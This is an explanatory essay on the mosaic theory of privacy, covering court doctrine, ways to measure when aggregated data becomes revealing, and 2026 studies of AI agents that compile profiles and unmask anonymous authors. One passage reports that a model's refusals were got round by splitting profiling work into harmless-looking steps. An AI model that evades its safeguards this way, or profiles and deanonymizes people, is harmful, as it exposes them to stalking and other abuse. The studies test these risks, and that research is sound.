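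An officer can know which tool she is about to use, so this proposal largely meets the notice objection. It would also apply to a network of license plate readers before anyone had counted the sightings of a particular car. It is less suited to general-purpose tools, because a test based on capability treats every use of a tool alike. Police can use a computer connected to the internet to track thousands of people or to look up one shop's opening hours. The proposal also would not cover a team of detectives who follow a man on foot for a month, since their methods are too expensive to use on everyone.

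Under Wilson's two-step reading of *Carpenter*, a court still considers the quantity of data, but only after considering its type. Wilson found that many lower courts already prioritized type, and suggested that the two steps might lead to a rule based on type alone. That is close to what happened to phone location data in *Chatrie*.

Courts may still need Wilson's second step in plate reader cases. A judge could find that sightings from a national network would reveal a driver's habits if police had enough of them, and still have to decide whether eight photographs or fifty sightings are enough. Wilson's two steps establish when to ask that question but do not set a number, which some researchers have tried to find with machine learning.

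## Can the point at which a collection reveals too much be measured?

In *Jones*, Scalia complained that Alito had not explained why four weeks of tracking was too long. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and three colleagues looked for an explanation in machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in one set of data and uses them to make predictions about another. Other researchers have measured what surveillance costs, or how few facts are enough to identify one person among many. These approaches all produce numbers, but they measure different things.

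### Prediction

Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues (2014) argued in *When Enough Is Enough* that a mosaic exists once a person's location history allows accurate predictions about things nobody observed, such as her ethnicity or whether she has a partner. To find that point, an analyst would train a program on many people's movements, plot its accuracy against the length of observation, and look for a sharp upward bend in the curve. Where the curve is getting steeper, the police learn more from each further hour of observation than from the hour before. Steepness alone shows only that they learn a lot from a little observation.

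The steepness of the curve is the first derivative of accuracy with respect to time, and a sharp bend is a high second derivative. The authors illustrate this with an invented curve and place the point where a mosaic forms at about 108 hours, or four and a half days. Even on this curve, the bend is hard to locate. The second derivative is still growing at 120 hours. They chose 108 because the second derivative grew most in the twelve hours before it, by 0.19 on their scale, but it grew by 0.17 in both the previous and the next twelve-hour periods.

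A bend also doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate, since accuracy could climb sharply from only 10 percent to 20. Bellovin and colleagues therefore add a threshold of 50 percent. If the program gives one answer to a private question a higher probability than that, the answer is more likely than all the others together, and they would treat the result as a violation of privacy. This threshold ignores what an observer could guess without any data. If nine in ten residents of a town were born in the United States, a program can say so of every resident and be right 90 percent of the time. Tracking that raises the estimated probability that a man has a rare illness from one in a thousand to two in five reveals a great deal about him but stays below the threshold.

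The paper's real curves came from a 2012 study of mobile phone data by Yaniv Altshuler and colleagues. Accuracy in identifying someone's partner improved dramatically after five days of data. Accuracy in predicting whether a person was born in America jumped at about 20 days, and accuracy in predicting ethnicity jumped at about five weeks and again at about 27 weeks. The ethnicity graph is the most striking, but it has little to do with following a car, because the program worked from a network of text messages, according to its caption as reproduced in the lecture slides *When Enough is Enough* (Bellovin, 2016).

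The authors tentatively recommend a limit of one week, although none of these jumps came at that point. They based the limit on research into how predictable people's movements are. Chaoming Song and colleagues calculated in 2010, from the phone records of 45,000 people, that human movement is potentially 93 percent predictable. Adam Sadilek and John Krumm found that a person's location today is a good predictor of their location exactly a week later. In Columbia Engineering's *Using Computers to Influence the Law*, Bellovin said that an observer can get "a remarkably full picture of someone's life in just seven days".

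A week is a sensible guess because most people's routines repeat weekly. But both studies were about predicting where people will be, not their religion or health. An observer who watches for seven days also sees only one Wednesday, so she can't tell a weekly psychiatrist appointment from a single visit unless she already knows how such appointments usually work.

The paper describes an experiment that would use the questions detectives actually ask, but reports that nobody had carried it out and expresses doubt that anyone could. It describes a week as "an upper bound in the average case" and cites evidence that less might be enough. In one early study, three days of GPS data showed with 93 percent accuracy whether a driver was going home, to work or somewhere else.

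Orin Kerr published a rebuttal titled "No, machine learning doesn't resolve how the mosaic theory applies" (listed in beSpacific's *Enough is Enough*). He argued that a line at one week does not fit earlier versions of the theory, according to The Living Library's *How Long Is Too Long?*. Bellovin (2014) replied in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* that the paper used the definition in *Maynard*, where the harm came from what a series of observations implies. He added that Kerr had asked how courts would know when a mosaic exists. But Bellovin called the one-week line tentative and agreed that it was still unsettled whether courts should adopt the theory.

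Both are partly right, because *Maynard* and *Jones* contain several versions of the theory. Prediction is a good measure of what worried Sotomayor, and it fits Ginsburg's point about how much a month of trips reveals. It doesn't help answer Ginsburg's question about what a stranger might observe, or Alito's about what police could afford.

### Cost

In *Jones*, Alito joked that matching a GPS tracker in the eighteenth century would have taken a very tiny constable hidden in a coach for weeks. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, criticized his opinion for relying on falling costs without giving any figures, and provided some cost figures themselves.

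An FBI agent's time costs an estimated $50 an hour. To follow a car without being noticed, agents box it in with five cars, which costs $275 an hour including fuel and wear. Two agents need about an hour to install a GPS tracker and another hour to remove it, which costs $200, and the tracking service costs $40 a month.

| Method | One day | 28 days | 28-day cost compared with GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
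| Five cars, covertly | $6,600 | $184,800 | 770 times |
| One car with a beeper | $2,720 | $70,760 | 295 times |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $240 | the same |
| Phone location from Sprint (2009 price) | $30 | $30 | one-eighth |

In the first row, 28 days are 672 hours, which at $275 an hour comes to $184,800, or 770 times $240. A beeper saves much less because two agents still have to follow it by car, so the five cars cost only about 2.6 times as much. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the older one did. On these figures, the rule would leave the holding in *Knotts* intact and make the monitoring in *Jones* a search. It also avoids having to survey people about what they expect.

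Cost is most persuasive as a measure when police watch many people at once. After *Jones*, the FBI said it had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following the same targets with teams of five would have required 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the Bureau employed.

However, the rule implies a time limit. A tracker costs $240 whether it runs for an hour or a month, so the ratio depends on how long police use it. According to the paper, GPS should be compared with the previous generation of technology, the beeper. Following a beeper for *h* hours costs $200 + $105*h*, which reaches ten times $240 after about 21 hours. Using a tracker for one afternoon would therefore not be a search. If the monthly fee fell from $40 to $10, the limit would drop to about 18 hours, so how long police could track a car without a warrant would depend partly on the price of a service contract.

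The rule also misses gradual change because it compares each technique only with the one before it. Three new techniques in a row, each nine times cheaper than the last, would cut the cost of surveillance by a factor of 729 without triggering the rule.

Bankston and Soltani admit that a factor of ten is "somewhat arbitrary" and offer cost as one consideration among others. Their figures leave out the price of equipment and the time investigators spend reviewing what they collect. Reading and comparing pages is most of the work of building a profile from public web pages, and AI agents make that work cheaper. Like Slobogin's time limits, the rule does not depend on what police learn.

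### How few facts single out one person

The activists who sued over the Baltimore planes took their figure of 95 percent from *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three co-authors. The researchers picked a few places and times at random from a phone user's record and counted how many people in the dataset had been at all of them. If only one person had, those points were enough to single out the user. Four points were usually enough, even though cell towers give only a rough location.

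Bellovin and colleagues illustrate the method with an example of three people who walk together from Union Square to Washington Square in New York. Those two points match all three walkers. If one then goes to the East Village, one to the West Village and one to Little Italy, a third point is enough to tell them apart. Some points distinguish people better than others. De Montjoye's team noted that being on the MIT campus at 3 a.m. is more likely to distinguish someone than being in downtown Boston on a Friday evening.

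Critics said that people looked unique only because the datasets were small. One critic, Khaled El Emam, estimated that in a dataset of about 20 million people, four points would single out as few as 1 percent. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this on three months of records from a million phone users. With three points, the share of people singled out fell only from 98 percent in a sample of 100,000 to 93 percent in the full million. They also checked El Emam's method, which assumes that everyone who is not unique has exactly one double. Starting from 200,000 users and two points, the method predicted that 30 percent of the million would be unique, but about 70 percent were.

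Farzanehfar and colleagues used a model to estimate that four points would single out 93 percent of people in a country of 60 million. Under milder assumptions, they proved that four points would single out at least 22 percent and five points at least 87 percent. The strong form of the objection about size therefore fails, although nobody has shown that the original 95 percent holds for a whole country.

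The more recent *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) shows how little an observer needs to know about times. The researchers used data on the movements of 100,000 phone users in Japan over 75 days, published with the real dates and coordinates hidden. They identified the city as Nagoya by comparing the density of movement with population maps. They then recovered the dates from public holidays and from one very quiet Saturday, when a typhoon had struck.

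One place and time singled out about 13 percent of these users, and two singled out about 97 percent. Even without times, the general areas of a person's home and workplace were together unique for about 68 percent. Adding one more place the person often visited raised this to 91 percent, and adding two raised it to 98 percent.

The finding about home and work matters most for profiles, because an adult's home and workplace are among the easiest things to learn from public pages. The exact percentage would be lower for the whole city, since Nagoya has far more than 100,000 residents and some people missing from the data must share a home and work area with someone in it.

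Somebody still has to match a unique record to a name, as with the dots over Baltimore, and the record may not reveal anything private. In the opening example, the user supplied the woman's name, but uniqueness still matters because it lets an agent decide that the runner, the church volunteer and the sister in the holiday photographs are the same woman and not three people with similar names.

### Counting identity in bits

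Facts other than locations can also single people out, and information theory measures them all in one unit, the bit. One bit cuts a group of candidates in half. A fact that is true of one person in *N* provides log₂ *N* bits, so a birthday, which about one person in 365 shares, provides about 8.5. Singling out one person among the world's eight billion takes roughly 33 bits, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

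If facts are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the odds of another, their bits add up. Four ordinary facts might describe a hypothetical person: she is a woman, she lives in a town of 10,000 people, she is a teacher, and she works for the town's schools. The town has 100 teachers, and its schools employ 120 people, 90 of them teachers. Of those 90 teachers, 72 are women.

| Fact | How common it is | Bits if independent | Bits given the facts above | People who really match so far |
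|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 800,000 worldwide | 19.6 | 19.6 | 10,000 |
| Is a teacher | 1 in 100 in the town | 6.6 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Works for the town's schools | 120 in 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 90 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 72 |
| Total | | 33.6 | 26.7 | |

Simple addition gives 33.6 bits, which would leave an expected 0.6 people and suggest that she is probably the only match. In fact, 72 people match. The sum counts her employer as new information, even though nine in ten of the town's teachers work there. This adds about seven bits too many, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 120.

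Correlation can also make a fact reveal more. If the teacher were a man, his sex would reveal 2.3 bits instead of one, because only 18 of the 90 teachers are men. A large error can disappear quickly once someone learns an independent fact. Adding the woman's birthday to the four facts divides the 72 candidates by 365, so she is very probably the only match.

Farzanehfar and colleagues encountered a version of the same error with real data. When they replaced the places in people's records with places picked evenly from the whole map, their model overestimated how many people were unique. People visit popular places and places near one another, so each extra location rules out fewer people than simple multiplication suggests.

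A developer therefore could not limit an agent just by scoring each fact and adding up the scores, as in a simple privacy budget. The agent would need to know how facts correlate in the population, which often nobody knows. Bits are also a flawed measure of harm because they measure how rare a fact is, not how private it is. A birthday carries 8.5 bits and a diagnosis shared by one person in 20 carries only 4.3, but most people would much rather publish the birthday.

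### Why a fixed threshold falls

Suppose a court or a developer decides what level of accuracy is too revealing, then works out the smallest amount of data from which the best available program can reach it. As long as people's behavior and the level of detail in the records don't change, that amount can only stay the same or fall, because the old program still exists when a better one appears. Once it falls, a seven-day limit that was exactly right when it was set will allow more intrusion than intended.

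Bellovin and colleagues accepted that, under their own proposal, the point at which a mosaic forms depends on the algorithm, the question, and how closely the people in the training data resemble the target. A program trained on delivery drivers, for example, would do badly with a stay-at-home parent. They thought the threshold should be recalculated at least every few years, and that a threshold of one week would probably prove too long.

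The other measures also depend on the observer's tools. Surveillance costs less as tools get cheaper and replace paid labor. A unique location record becomes dangerous when an observer can match it with other data, such as a large collection of named photographs and posts. Even bits, which measure how few people share a fact, depend on tools in practice, because an observer has to extract the fact first. A person looking at a holiday photograph may see only a balcony and some sea, but a program that recognizes the hotel can reveal which town the family stayed in, and perhaps which week.

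Making the records less precise could raise the threshold again, but this is difficult. Mishra and colleagues added random errors on a scale of about a kilometer to the Nagoya data and could still tell which city it came from. Across the methods they tried, much of the pattern that exposes people remained unless the settings were strong enough to ruin the data for other uses.

Old data makes the problem worse because analysis improves after the data is collected. Police who lawfully collect six days of sightings under a seven-day limit can keep them, and a program written five years later may reveal more from those six days than a month of sightings could have revealed when the court set the limit. Bellovin and colleagues wanted the law to allow for this, and *Carpenter* gives courts some authority to consider systems still in development. But a limit that anticipates future programs rests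 on a guess, and revising the limit every few years would make it harder for officers to follow.

As Judge Flaum warned in *Tuggle*, a test based on what people expect lets the police do more as technology spreads. A test based on what a program can infer would let them do less as programs improve, and the permitted amount could eventually fall to a single record, which would make a threshold useless. Courts would then have to protect that kind of data in any amount, as the Supreme Court did for phone location records in *Chatrie*, or leave it unprotected.

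## Why should limits on police guide a private research agent?

All the court tests described so far limit what the government may do. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the Fourth Amendment's basic purpose is to protect people from "arbitrary invasions by governmental officials". A user who asks a research agent for everything public about a woman is not a governmental official, and neither is the company that built the agent. Under current law, *Maynard* and *Carpenter* therefore have no bearing on what a private agent may collect. Their reasoning may still be useful to developers, because much of it has nothing to do with police.

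### When a private party acts for the government

In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company dismissed an employee, and its representatives broke into his desk and safes and took his private papers. The company later gave some of them to the Department of Justice. The Supreme Court let the government keep them as evidence because no official had taken part in the theft.

The result changes if officials are responsible for the private act. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee at the Los Angeles airport opened a suspicious case and found cocaine. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had paid him for earlier tips, and he hoped for another reward. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the employee meant to help the police or had his own reasons. It held that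 he had acted as an instrument of the government because the DEA had encouraged him to make searches of that kind, even though nobody there had asked him to open that particular case.

If a detective types the woman's name into a research agent, the agent is a police tool, as the beeper in *Knotts* was. The same is probably true if police ask the company to have its agent watch for new posts about her. If a neighbor runs the agent for his own reasons and then takes its report to the police, he has acted privately. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), officers may generally look at what he has already found. If they ask him to run it again to find out more, he is probably acting for them.

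Even then, the Fourth Amendment applies only if the act would be a search if an officer did it. Under the public exposure rule, opening public pages is not a search, so a court would need something like the mosaic theory to limit a police department's use of an agent. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when users order them. They think following the Constitution is especially important for an agent acting under color of law, meaning with official authority. Developers of police agents therefore have to work out what the Fourth Amendment requires, while developers of private agents first need a reason to consult it.

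### Private watchers and compiled records

American law outside the Fourth Amendment also recognizes that combining facts can do harm. The *Maynard* panel cited a U.S. Supreme Court case about compiled records, *United States Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), in which journalists sought the FBI's rap sheet on Charles Medico. A state commission had said that organized crime figures dominated his family's company, which had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the files of two of Medico's brothers after they died but refused to release his, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which brought the case.

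The Court ruled for the FBI and exempted rap sheets on private citizens from disclosure as a category. It observed that 47 states restricted access to summaries of a person's criminal history, even though each arrest or conviction listed was a public record. Those restrictions are probably better evidence of a general norm than the ruling is, because nearly every state treated the summary differently from its parts. The Court also mentioned that rap sheets sometimes contained information about other people with similar names, a mistake an AI agent could make too.

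The U.S. Department of Justice newsletter article *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) celebrated the ruling as unanimous. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, rejected the categorical rule. He thought that releasing the rap sheet of a congressional candidate convicted of tax fraud five years earlier would hardly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. His example is a good reason to be wary of any flat ban on compiling public records.

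*Reporters Committee* was about what the government had to hand over, so it imposes no duty on a private person who compiles records. It did not prevent the journalists from visiting courthouses and compiling the same list themselves. Medico's practical obscurity depended on how much work that would take, and an agent can do the work with little effort wherever courts put their records online.

*Nader v. General Motors Corp.* (1970), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, concerned surveillance by a private company. Ralph Nader alleged that General Motors had learned he was about to publish *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book critical of its cars, and had set out to intimidate him. He said its agents questioned his acquaintances about his politics and sex life, tapped his phone, sent women to proposition him and followed him in public. He said one agent followed him into a bank and got close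 enough to see the denomination of the bills he was withdrawing. General Motors asked the court to dismiss his privacy claims, so the judges had to assume these allegations were true.

Chief Judge Stanley Fuld, writing for the majority, applied the law of the District of Columbia, where Nader lived. He wrote that merely gathering information about someone is not a wrong, and that seeking information open to public view does not invade a person's privacy. The interviews did not violate Nader's privacy, because he had taken the risk that his friends would talk. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about bank customers six years later in *Miller*. But Fuld added that surveillance in public can be so "overzealous" that the victim may sue, and he let the claim about following Nader go forward.

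This supports aggregation less than it may seem to, because Fuld's example was the bank, where the trouble was how close General Motors' agent came on one occasion. Judge Charles Breitel, in a concurrence joined by two colleagues, came much nearer to the mosaic theory, forty years before *Maynard*. He thought a company might invade someone's privacy through "extensive or exhaustive monitoring and cataloguing of acts normally disconnected and anonymous", even if no single act was confidential. That fairly describes what a research agent does when it builds a profile. But Breitel wrote for a minority of the court, and General Motors later settled for $425,000, so no jury decided how much surveillance was too much.

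In 1999, Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online information broker, for Amy Boyer's Social Security number and work address. A subcontractor got the address by phoning Boyer and lying about the reason for the call. Youens drove to her workplace, shot her dead as she left, and killed himself. Boyer's mother sued the broker. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker must take reasonable care in disclosing someone's personal information to a client because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable risks, especially if the broker knows neither the client nor the client's purpose.

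The court also held that a work address is not private if the public can readily see where the person works, so selling it cannot intrude on her seclusion. But the duty of care did not depend on whether the information was secret. Of the three cases, this one fits a research agent best, since the company behind the agent usually knows as little about its users as Docusearch knew about Youens. However, it is binding only in New Hampshire, and it does not address aggregation, because a single address was enough to get Boyer killed. It supports limits based on foreseeable harm, which may apply to a short report as well as a long one.

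### Scraping, speech and public data

Other decisions favor data collectors. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their workers were likely to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary order that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. The court thought the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits access to a computer "without authorization", probably does not cover pages that anyone can open without a password.

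The court also saw little evidence that people with public profiles expected privacy in them. LinkedIn replied that more than 50 million members had used a setting that let them edit their profiles without notifying their contacts. A worker might use it to hide a job search from her boss, and a company that keeps checking her profile for changes could reveal the search anyway. The court answered that members might simply not want to annoy their contacts, and that any privacy interest they kept did not outweigh hiQ's interest in staying in business. This answer is weak because the court considered what a single public profile reveals and said little about what an observer can infer from a series of edits.

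Later in 2022, the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. A scraper can thus comply with the anti-hacking law and still be liable for breach of contract. Website terms can apply automatically to anyone who uses a site, as Atkinson and Morrison explain in *Unsettled Law* (2024). But these terms mainly protect the site's owner, who can permit scraping even if the people on its pages object.

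*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) makes it harder for legislatures to restrict the compiling of data. Pharmacies sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data companies compiled the records, and drug makers used the results to plan sales visits. Vermont banned the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck down the law, six to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech under the First Amendment, and that Vermont had singled out drug marketers while letting others use the same data. He added that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances might have been easier to defend. *Sorrell* therefore leaves room for privacy laws, but a legislature that restricts compiling for only some purposes or speakers risks having its law struck down.

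Privacy statutes often exempt publicly available information. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, argue that these exemptions are too broad for indiscriminate scraping. They audited a popular AI training dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed résumés. Most people who post a résumé want employers to read it, but an exemption based only on whether the page was public treats an employer the same as a company that copies billions of pages.

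### The case for borrowing from law

If no law limits how much an agent may compile, its developer has to set the limit, and critics can question the developer's right to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues recall the 2024 dispute over Google's Gemini, which drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Many people concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. O'Keefe and colleagues call law more legitimate than values that developers choose. In a republic, elected representatives have to approve new laws, and independent courts interpret them. People also broadly agree on where to find the law and who settles disputes about its meaning, but they have no such agreement about ethics.

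Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, add that judges give public reasons and test rules against real disputes, so precedents accumulate. They say that developers' written principles for AI systems have come with few worked cases by comparison. The argument is persuasive for aggregation. A developer that wanted to limit profiles might well think of capping the number of facts. It would be less likely to foresee Kagan's officer who stops at noon and starts again at 12:30, or to ask whether four cameras on two bridges reveal much about a man's life. In court, each side has a strong reason to find flaws in the other's rule.

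However, these are mostly arguments for obeying the law, and a private agent that compiles a profile breaks no Fourth Amendment rule. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers could design AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to a human in the same position, even if those rules do not legally bind the system. This approach would not bring the profile under the Fourth Amendment, because the Amendment would not restrict a human private detective either. To apply the Amendment's limits to the agent, a developer must imagine it as a police officer, and needs a separate reason for doing so.

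Kolt and colleagues make another proposal that is more useful here. They imagine a user who tells an AI system to unmask anonymous social media accounts using public information, when the developer's standing instructions include only a vague phrase such as "respect privacy". They would have the system interpret the phrase as a lawyer might, by examining similar precedents and the purpose of the instruction. Used this way, *Maynard* and *Nader* help define the developer's word "privacy" but do not bind the agent. The method does not settle which precedents are similar, however. *Knotts* suggests that the agent may unmask the accounts because every clue was in plain view, while *Beautiful Struggle*, where the court worried about analysts putting names to anonymous dots, suggests that it should refuse.

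O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the legal basis for this and whether it is technically feasible. A developer that only borrows a norm does not need that legal basis, because it can write the norm into its own specification, but it still has to get the agent to follow the norm.

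### The case against

Police can arrest people, and prosecutors can use what police find to send people to prison, as they did with Antoine Jones. A private user with a profile of someone can do neither, which is a good reason to hold police to stricter rules. But private users can stalk, blackmail or fire people, and they don't face some of the constraints that police do. An officer usually has a supervisor and may have to defend the search in court, whereas nobody reviewed Youens's reasons before he got the address.

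People who look things up also have rights and often have good motives. A tenant may want to know whether a landlord has cheated others, and the requesters in *Reporters Committee* were looking into a possible link between organized crime and defense contracts. The First Amendment, like the Fourth, restricts the government, so a company that limits its own agent does not violate a user's constitutional right to speak. *Sorrell* would matter if a state required the same limit. Still, a company that serves millions of people could damage journalism with a badly drawn rule, even if the rule is legal.

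Police limits are hard to apply to private users in practice because private users cannot get warrants. When police reach a threshold, they can take their evidence to a magistrate and ask to continue. If a developer copied the threshold without the warrant, a requirement for permission would become a prohibition, and private users would face a stricter rule than the police do. If the developer instead allowed exceptions, the agent or the company would have to judge the user's reasons, usually with no way to check them.

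The doctrine is also unsettled. The justices wrote five opinions in *Chatrie*, and trial judges have since disagreed about license plate readers. This weakens the argument from legitimacy, which O'Keefe and colleagues base on elected legislatures and broad agreement about what counts as law. Judges created the mosaic theory, and other judges reject it. Legislatures have often exempted public information from the privacy laws they wrote for private companies, which counts against applying these limits to a private agent.

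Kolt and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that law should be only a lower bound on how AI systems behave. Leaving profiling legal is not the same as recommending it, so a developer is free to be stricter. But a stricter limit is the developer's own value judgment, and the developer cannot claim that the public approved it. It can still draw on the courts' reasons and examples, which are useful whether or not the theory ever wins a majority.

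Finally, the Fourth Amendment is US law, but research agents work across borders. Kolt and colleagues note that an AI system might be governed by the law of several places, including where its servers, its developer, its user and the people it affects are located. The woman in the opening example might live in France. European data protection law generally applies to private companies and covers personal data even when it is public, so a developer that consulted only US court decisions would be relying on law that protects her less.

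### What depends on state power

Warrants and probable cause make sense only for an investigator who has official powers and answers to a judge. The same is true of excluding evidence, because a private user usually isn't gathering it for a trial. Sotomayor's fear that officials could learn people's politics and religion "more or less at will" depends partly on state power, since a government can punish its opponents. But an employer who learns that a worker is organizing a union can also punish her.

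Ginsburg's point that a month of trips reveals more than each trip does is about information, so it holds whoever compiles the trips. Alito's point about cost also applies to private actors, because the expense of surveillance used to protect people from jealous former partners as well as from the police. General Motors could afford to have Nader followed, but most people with a grudge could not. Kolt and colleagues make the related point that an action that is harmless when humans take it can be harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems.

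The public exposure rule is partly about private people, because it depends on what a member of the public might see. The *Maynard* panel thought that a stranger would almost certainly never persist in collecting so much information about Jones, but a research agent makes such collection easy for its user. If private profiles built this way become common, a court that applies the same test may let the police compile them without a warrant. Judge Flaum warned about this kind of erosion in *Tuggle*. A developer that limits private profiling may therefore also help to preserve the limits on police.

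## How much can a research agent find out about a person from public sources?

Ginsburg and Alito both reasoned that compiling a complete record of someone's movements takes more work than almost anyone would put in. In 2026, several research teams measured how much work an AI agent needs to assemble a comparable record from the public web. Some gave the agent a name and asked for everything else about the person, while others gave it an anonymous account or interview and asked for the name.

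### Profiles built from a name

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, divided what an agent can learn about a person into three tiers. Exposed information, such as an email address on a staff page, is available to anyone who searches. Inferred information follows from the context of a single page, as when a blogger's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" suggests that she lives in Melbourne. The third tier, which the researchers call "aggregated mosaic information", appears on no single page, and an agent can find it only by combining several.

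They then asked 60 people, recruited through mailing lists and academic networks, to imagine a stranger looking them up in six settings, including dating, online gaming and communication between neighbors. In every setting, participants rated aggregated information as the most invasive and exposed information as the least. But they disagreed about whether profiling someone from public data invades privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to a severe one. Sentelle and Ginsburg had disagreed similarly about public trips. The sample is too small, and too familiar with AI, to show what most people think.

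For the main test, the researchers built an agent that searches the web, reads pages and photographs, and plans further searches based on what it finds. It started with the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Three doctoral students did the same task by hand, and human annotators checked the facts. Multiplying the number of facts by the error rate gives the number of false facts per person.

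| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Accuracy | False facts per person | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search and reasoning turned on | 9 | 92% | under 1 | 5 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 | 5 |
| Agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 21 | 14 |
| Agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 7 | 21 |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 0 | 18 |

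The paper's abstract describes profiles that are over 90 percent accurate, take less than 10 minutes to compile and cost under $3, but these figures come from different runs. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took slightly longer than the students. The GPT-4o agent was fast enough to match the abstract, but it refused 30 percent of the requests, and the paper gives no price for it.

The Gemini agent was still much cheaper than a student, at about three cents per fact. A student's 18 minutes would cost about $15, or a dollar per fact, at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent.

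However, these profiles were less intrusive than one might assume from the number of facts in them. The most common kinds of fact were professional accomplishments and links to online accounts, which the survey participants had rated among the less sensitive. They had given health and finances the highest possible sensitivity score, and the agent found very little about either.

Online information about computer scientists is also unusually well organized, so the researchers ran the agent, using GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers reviewed their own profiles and confirmed 92 percent of the facts, which is better evidence of accuracy because they knew the truth. But only 70 percent of the source pages passed the check, compared with more than 99 percent for the computer scientists, so the agent probably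 had more trouble telling which pages were about the right person.

One volunteer had a personal homepage that led to a public social media account about hobbies. No single post was sensitive, but the agent used the places and dates of many posts to work out the volunteer's weekly travel between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it. The FBI had needed a tracker on Antoine Jones's Jeep to learn his routine, whereas this volunteer had published the places and dates one post at a time.

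Commercial safeguards had uneven effects. A research product running on Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request, but the same model refused only 3 percent when the researchers' agent gave it the work in pieces. Telling the models not to profile private individuals made almost no difference, probably because summarizing one page or comparing two facts looks harmless on its own. A safeguard that judges each step separately can miss what the steps reveal together, as can the sequential approach in Fourth Amendment law.

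### Names found from anonymous text

An agent can also find the name behind an anonymous account, which researchers call deanonymization. A woman might ask medical questions under a pseudonym and discuss her job under her own name. Anyone who links the two accounts can put her name, job and medical questions in one profile.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can identify the people behind anonymous accounts. To be able to check the agent's answers, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search to identify each user. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, so 90 percent of the names it gave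 were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours.

In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 percent precision, their system found 45 percent of the matches. An older statistical method found 0.1 percent. The researchers acknowledge that these people, who had openly linked their accounts, had probably taken less care than someone who wants to stay hidden.

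Another of their experiments measured the effect of quantity, using 9,781 people who discussed films on Reddit. It treated each person's posts in the main film forum and in smaller ones as two separate accounts. At 90 percent precision, the system matched 3 percent of people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Hardly anyone would call a remark about one film private, so this is good evidence for the mosaic theory's factual claim that harmless observations can become revealing in sufficient numbers.

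More recent models also succeed with less tidy clues. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews, without names, based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best setups identified 47 to 48 percent of these people. These setups included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Success depended heavily on the person's occupation. When only confident answers were counted, the agents across all the setups identified an average of 51 percent of professors but 6 percent of actors, probably because a professor's research topics and employer narrow the search more than an actor's film credits do.

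Some models can name the author of an anonymous text without searching the web. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the writers of 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had ever been public, so the model could not have memorized the answers. It also named the accounts behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older.

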